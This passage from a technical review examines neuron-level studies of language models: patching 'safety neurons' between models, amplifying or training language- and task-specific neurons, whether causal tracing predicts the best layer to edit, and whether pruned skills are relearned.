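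To test these neurons, Chen and colleagues generated each answer one token at a time. For each token, they ran the safer model on the text so far and recorded these neurons' 20,000 activations. They put these in place of the same neurons' activations in the other model, which then generated the next token. They added that token to the text and repeated the process until the answer was complete.

Another trained model rated how harmful the answers were. Chen and colleagues report that patching restored more than 90% of the safety performance. That figure is the patched model's rating divided by the safer model's on one set of prompts, Beavertails. The table instead shows the percentage of DPO's improvement that patching recovered, calculated from the paper's ratings on four sets of prompts.

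| Model | Beavertails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102 | 104 | 81 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 87 | 82 | 74 |
| Gemma 7B | 81 | 67 | 71 | 77 |

The effect is smaller by this measure, but still large, and it extends to prompts that Chen and colleagues had not used to find the neurons. Patching the original pretrained models, which had not even been fine-tuned on conversations, closed about two thirds of the gap between them and the DPO model on Beavertails. The patched models' perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, so they had not become safer by losing the ability to write. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

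This control shows that the effect depends on which neurons one patches. But it is not a very demanding test, because most random neurons had almost the same activations in both models, so patching them changed little. Only 876 neurons in Llama 2 had a change score above 0.1.

Chen and colleagues' training method also favoured a result in terms of neurons. They used (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and multiplies activations by trained factors, and applied it only to the feed-forward layers. Every difference between the models therefore began in those layers, so patching all the neurons would have restored all of the safety. Full fine-tuning could also change the attention heads, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how it would affect their findings.

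As with the copying heads that Prakash and colleagues patched, the recipient may be receiving a decision that earlier parts of the donor made. The result shows that the neurons are sufficient to pass on the safer behaviour while the donor is running, but not that they are sufficient to produce it. A stricter test would copy only the trained factors for the 20,000 neurons into the recipient and run it without the donor.

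The selection was at least stable across random seeds, with five training runs producing lists that overlapped by more than 95%. The highest-scoring neurons promoted words about food, conjunctions or closing brackets rather than words related to safety. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO reduces toxicity mostly through neurons other than the obviously toxic ones.

### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

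Chen and colleagues repeated the search after training the models to be helpful instead of harmless. About 15,000 neurons appeared on both the safety and helpfulness lists. If each list had 20,000 neurons, the expected overlap by chance in Llama 2 would be about 1,100. In that model, the safety and helpfulness rankings were also much more similar to each other than to the rankings for reasoning or for extracting information from text.

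They then replaced the shared neurons' activations in the helpful models with those from the safety-trained models. The answers became safer in all three model families but somewhat less helpful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can accompany safety training, arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

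Part of the overlap may come from the change score itself. Multiplying an activation of 5 by 1.1 changes it by 0.5, while doing the same to an activation of 0.5 changes it by only 0.05, so neurons that are usually very active will tend to rank high after any kind of training. Dividing each neuron's change by its typical activation would be a simple way to check for this. The weaker match with reasoning shows that this is not the whole explanation. The safety and helpfulness datasets also came from the same collection of conversations, which may account for some of the overlap.

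The number of safety neurons depends on how researchers define them. The 2025 version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, still puts them at about 5% of all neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful requests and found that they make up less than 1%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a very small group that regulates safety across several languages. A neuron whose activation changes in training need not be crucial afterwards, so these studies may be counting different kinds of neurons.

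## Training, amplifying and relearning after the units are located

An engineer could copy located units into another model, or could amplify or train them in the same model to improve a skill, or delete them to remove it. If the units hold the skill, amplifying or training them should work better than doing the same to other units, and deleting them should remove the skill permanently.

### Setting language neurons to typical values

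In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how well Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-weight Mistral Nemo perform in weaker languages. They trained each model on English examples of a task, then tested it in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and XQuAD, in which the model copies the answer to a question from a passage.

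They located each language's neurons with LAPE, and separately with a method that counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high threshold. During the test, they replaced these neurons' activations with constants, such as each neuron's average or 90th percentile activation on Wikipedia text in the target language.

Setting the neurons to a constant never raised XNLI accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and sometimes lowered it by much more. In Mistral Nemo, setting LAPE's Hindi neurons to their 90th percentile lowered Hindi accuracy from 76.1% to 66.9%. On XQuAD, using the average or the 90th percentile lowered the share of exactly correct answers in 19 of 24 comparisons and raised it in four. The largest rise was in Chinese, where Llama went from 56% to 61% with the second method's neurons set to their averages. Doing the same with LAPE's Chinese neurons lowered the score to 10%.

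That drop exaggerates the damage, because F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. In Mistral Nemo, the same intervention halved the share of exactly correct Chinese answers, from 47% to 24%, but F1 hardly changed (74.9 and 74.0). The model was apparently still finding the right part of the passage but copying slightly too much or too little of it.

Setting a neuron to a constant is also an odd way to amplify it because, like mean ablation, it removes the variation that carries information about the text. Mondal and colleagues conclude that language neurons also contribute to the task. The damage they observed fits this conclusion, but they did not test an intervention that strengthens the neurons while preserving their variation.

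*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports another failure. The researchers used XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, both to locate neurons and to test the effect of amplifying them, and saw no sign of improvement. They suspect that XWinograd contains too little text for LAPE to work well.

### Training language neurons on English examples

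Mondal and colleagues also trained the located neurons, using a LoRA update with a mask that left all other neurons unchanged. The table shows XNLI accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B with neurons located by LAPE.

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| English and target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
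| Ten random neurons per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

Training language neurons did no better than training random ones or none at all. But the attention layers were also trained in every condition, and they may have learned nearly everything that could be learned from the examples. For Mistral Nemo, results are reported only for random neurons, so the conditions can't be compared.

The training examples were also in English. LAPE selects Vietnamese neurons partly because they are rarely active in other languages, and a neuron that is almost inactive during training receives only small updates. The learning rate for XNLI was 10⁻⁶, which is very low for LoRA. The experiment therefore shows that training these neurons on English examples adds little to attention training, but it does not show that training them on Vietnamese text would fail.

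### Training them on text in the target language

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues ran an experiment without these problems in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025). They froze the attention layers, located neurons with LAPE and trained only those neurons' input and output weights, on up to 100 million tokens of text in the target language. Their learning rate was 100 times higher. They did this for 12 languages scarce in training data, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained between 1,150 neurons (Georgian) and 6,020 (Welsh), or 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's weights.

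The table shows this model's average scores across the 12 languages. The translation column is the mean of four BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference. The next column is the average accuracy on reading comprehension and topic classification in the target language, and the last is the average score on six general tests.

| What they trained | Translation | Reading and topics | General tests |
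|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 53.7 | 63.1 |
| All weights | 9.8 | 16.2 | 25.5 |
| LoRA on feed-forward layers | 20.7 | 45.0 | 56.1 |
| Random neurons | 22.1 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 22.4 | 55.9 | 63.0 |

Training language neurons improved translation without lowering scores on general tests, so training located neurons can improve a model's ability in a language. But training random neurons produced 92% of that gain in translation. The main advantage of training language neurons was that the model forgot less of what it could already do.

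This advantage may come from the neurons' position. Most language neurons were in the upper layers, while Gurgurov and colleagues drew the random neurons evenly from all layers, including the more fragile early layers. Training random neurons from the same layers as the language neurons would test this.

The neurons may also be less specific than their name suggests. The researchers compared activity only among the 12 target languages, so a neuron that is often active in both Welsh and English could count as a Welsh neuron.

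Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, scored higher in all 12 languages, with gains from 2.1 points for Slovak to 21.5 for Maltese. Mistral Nemo's score rose 17.7 points for Maltese but fell by between 0.2 and 2.4 points for Latvian, Nepali and Slovenian.

### Choosing a bridge language

After Mondal and colleagues reported negative results, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* whether neurons that two languages share might be more useful. They used these neurons, without amplifying or training them, to choose a bridge, an intermediate language that the prompt tells the model to use. Naming English as the bridge raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy at translating Arabic words into Hebrew from 47.0% to 64.5%.

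To choose a bridge language, they first found the neurons among the most often active in both the source and the target language. For each of six candidate languages, they then measured how strongly the activations of these shared neurons depended on those of the candidate's neurons in the middle layers. They chose the candidate for which this dependence was strongest.

Choosing the bridge language based on neurons raised LLaMA 3's accuracy by an average of 9.8 points across the 12 language pairs that did not include English, compared with 8.9 for always choosing English. In Mistral 7B, the gains were 4.1 and 5.0 points, respectively. Nearly all of the benefit comes from having a bridge language in the prompt, and choosing it based on neurons is on average no better than always choosing English. These results don't contradict the failure to improve performance in a language by changing its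 neurons, because the study changed only the prompt.

### Training the neurons for a task

Leng and Xiong trained neurons located for tasks instead of languages. If a is a neuron's activation and L is the model's error on examples of the task, the neuron's score is

|a × ∂L/∂a|

Leng and Xiong call the neurons with the highest scores task-specific. The score is a linear estimate of how much the error would change if the activation were zero. It uses a single gradient, so it has the weaknesses that integrated gradients address. Leng and Xiong justify the linear estimate by noting that the activation function has almost no curvature, but the activation also affects the error through all the later layers, which are nonlinear.

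In Llama-2-7b, training only the top 10% of neurons raised average accuracy on six classification tasks from 53.3% to 83.2%, which was 87% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on all the tasks. Training a random 10% raised accuracy only to 54.8%. On six text-generation tasks, training the located neurons produced 67% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

The control, which trained a random 10% of neurons, did suspiciously badly on MNLI. It trained hundreds of millions of weights but reached only 34.7% accuracy, slightly below the untrained model's 35.3%. Wang and colleagues had done far better on MNLI with a much smaller model by training a soft prompt of fewer than 100,000 numbers. The random neurons may have failed because of the training settings rather than because they could not learn the task.

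Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They trained 10% of the neurons on three classification tasks and tested the model on three others. They varied how many of the trained neurons were also on the located lists for the test tasks, and apparently drew the rest at random from the whole model. With an overlap of 10%, average accuracy on the test tasks rose from 52.4% before training to 80.2%. Most of the trained neurons must have been chosen at random, yet the model learned something that carried over to new tasks.

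Raising the overlap to 100% increased accuracy only to 82.2%. In similar comparisons with other task types and larger shares of neurons, raising it from 10% to 100% added 1.3 to 2.8 points. As Leng and Xiong conclude, overlap between tasks predicts transfer, but here about 93% of the improvement on new tasks was already present at the lowest overlap.

They also varied the share of neurons they trained. When they trained on three tasks at once, performance on those tasks peaked with the top 70% of neurons for classification and the top 50% for generation. They attribute the decline above those shares to interference between tasks. When they trained on one task at a time, performance kept rising as they trained more neurons, so the peaks don't measure how many neurons a task needs.

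These shares are hard to reconcile with the idea that a task depends on a small group of neurons. Half of the neurons in Llama-2-7b is about 176,000, and lists of that size overlap whatever the tasks are. At that size, the combined list for the three classification tasks used in training overlapped by 84.5% with the combined list for the three test tasks. Random lists of the same size, combined in the same way, would overlap by about 78%. The results suggest that neurons become gradually less useful down the ranking, with no cutoff between task-specific neurons and the rest.

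Training different neurons for each task may still reduce forgetting. When a model learned four tasks in sequence, training only each task's top neurons gave a final average accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 47.1% for training all weights. O-LoRA, a version of LoRA designed to keep the updates for different tasks from interfering, reached 76.1%. Leng and Xiong do not report a control that trains a different random set of neurons for each task, which might also have reduced forgetting.

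### Causal tracing and the best place to edit

Random neurons can learn a skill because many parts of a network can change its output. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found something similar for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which examined whether the layers where a method locates a fact are the best ones to edit when changing it. They studied whole feed-forward layers instead of single neurons.

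They located facts with causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter records the outputs of its layers. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The experimenter keeps the noise but restores the recorded outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token.

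The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.401, their effect would be 0.4. A large effect means the outputs of those layers contain enough information about the subject for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited the model to give a false answer, one layer at a time. Their main method, ROME, changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact. In layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

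The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This result alone is weak evidence against tracing, because ROME was over 96% successful in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for the tracing effect to explain.

In a better test, Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods with five goals, including erasing a fact and making the right answer more likely. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in the results. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same situation as in tracing.

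The best place to edit a fact can differ from the place where it was located because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 give "Seattle" a lead of 5 over "Paris" in the logits. An edit to layer 6 that raises the logit for "Paris" by 8 will change the answer, even if the later layers still add the same amount for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that it seems to conflict with evidence that layers are not interchangeable.

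A successful edit is weak evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made. Dai and colleagues doubled or silenced knowledge neurons, which showed that those neurons can affect an answer. Evidence that the fact is located there would also require the same intervention to fail elsewhere in the model.

### Relearning after pruning

Deleting the located units may remove a skill only until someone trains the model again, if other parts of the network can learn it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this in small models fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words, then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. Relearning through further training is different from the self-repair that follows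 the removal of an attention head, which happens immediately and without any change in the weights.

They then retrained the models on the original task. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
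| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability when pruned and regained most of it within two epochs, not much less than the three that the original fine-tuning took. To show that some of the skill had survived pruning, the researchers would need to compare the pruned model with an equally damaged one that had never learned the task.

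The DistilGPT2 results undermine the claim that the method found the neurons that matter most. Pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the located ones, and the model took longer to recover. Lo and colleagues report no random control for DistilBERT. DistilGPT2 also ended with a higher score than it started with, so part of the apparent recovery probably comes from more training.

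The "neurons" also appear to be entries of the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons. The paper places neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT, which is consistent with numbering 768 entries per layer and counting the starting vectors as layer 0. The results therefore don't directly show what happens after pruning a feed-forward layer's hidden units.

Lo and colleagues also examined which neurons represented place names after retraining. In DistilBERT, the layer with the most neurons that responded strongly to place names shifted from the sixth to the fourth. One neuron that had been most active on words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded strongly to words such as "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. Many neurons that took on the concept had responded to related words before, though the researchers caution that the relationship is loose. Their measure ranks neurons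 against one another, so some will always be at the top, however weakly they respond to place names.

### Recovery in larger models

Larger models can also regain some of what they lose through pruning. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much more active each was on the model's own task than on conversation and questions about a passage. Removing the top 10% reduced accuracy to about zero, and the models often wrote nonsense. Output on the other two tasks changed much less, so the damage was at least partly specific to the model's own task.

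They did not retrain the models after removing those neurons, but they did after removing the neurons least specific to the task, using LoRA for two epochs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models with 35% of their neurons removed.

| Model | Original | After pruning | After retraining | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
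| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

Siam and colleagues kept the most task-specific neurons, but retraining recovered only part of the lost performance. With 10% of neurons removed, the 7-billion-weight maths model scored 92.2% before retraining and 92.6% after. A model can therefore lose performance permanently when too little of the network remains, whether or not the missing neurons held the skill. The retraining was brief and used a narrow set of examples, so longer training might have recovered more.

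How much of an ability retraining restores also depends on the ability and the training data. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that retraining on Wikipedia text restored next-word prediction well but question answering much less, perhaps partly because the training data contained no question-answering exercises. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026), retraining raised the overall average by only 0.005 to 0.010, depending on the data, with most of the gain in following instructions. Neither study targeted the units for one skill when pruning.

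Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on school maths with its located neurons fixed at zero, and the model still learned the skill. Their experiment comes closer to testing whether a large model needs such neurons to regain a skill, although it tested learning rather than relearning. The result suggests that deleting the located neurons would not stop someone from teaching the model the skill again.
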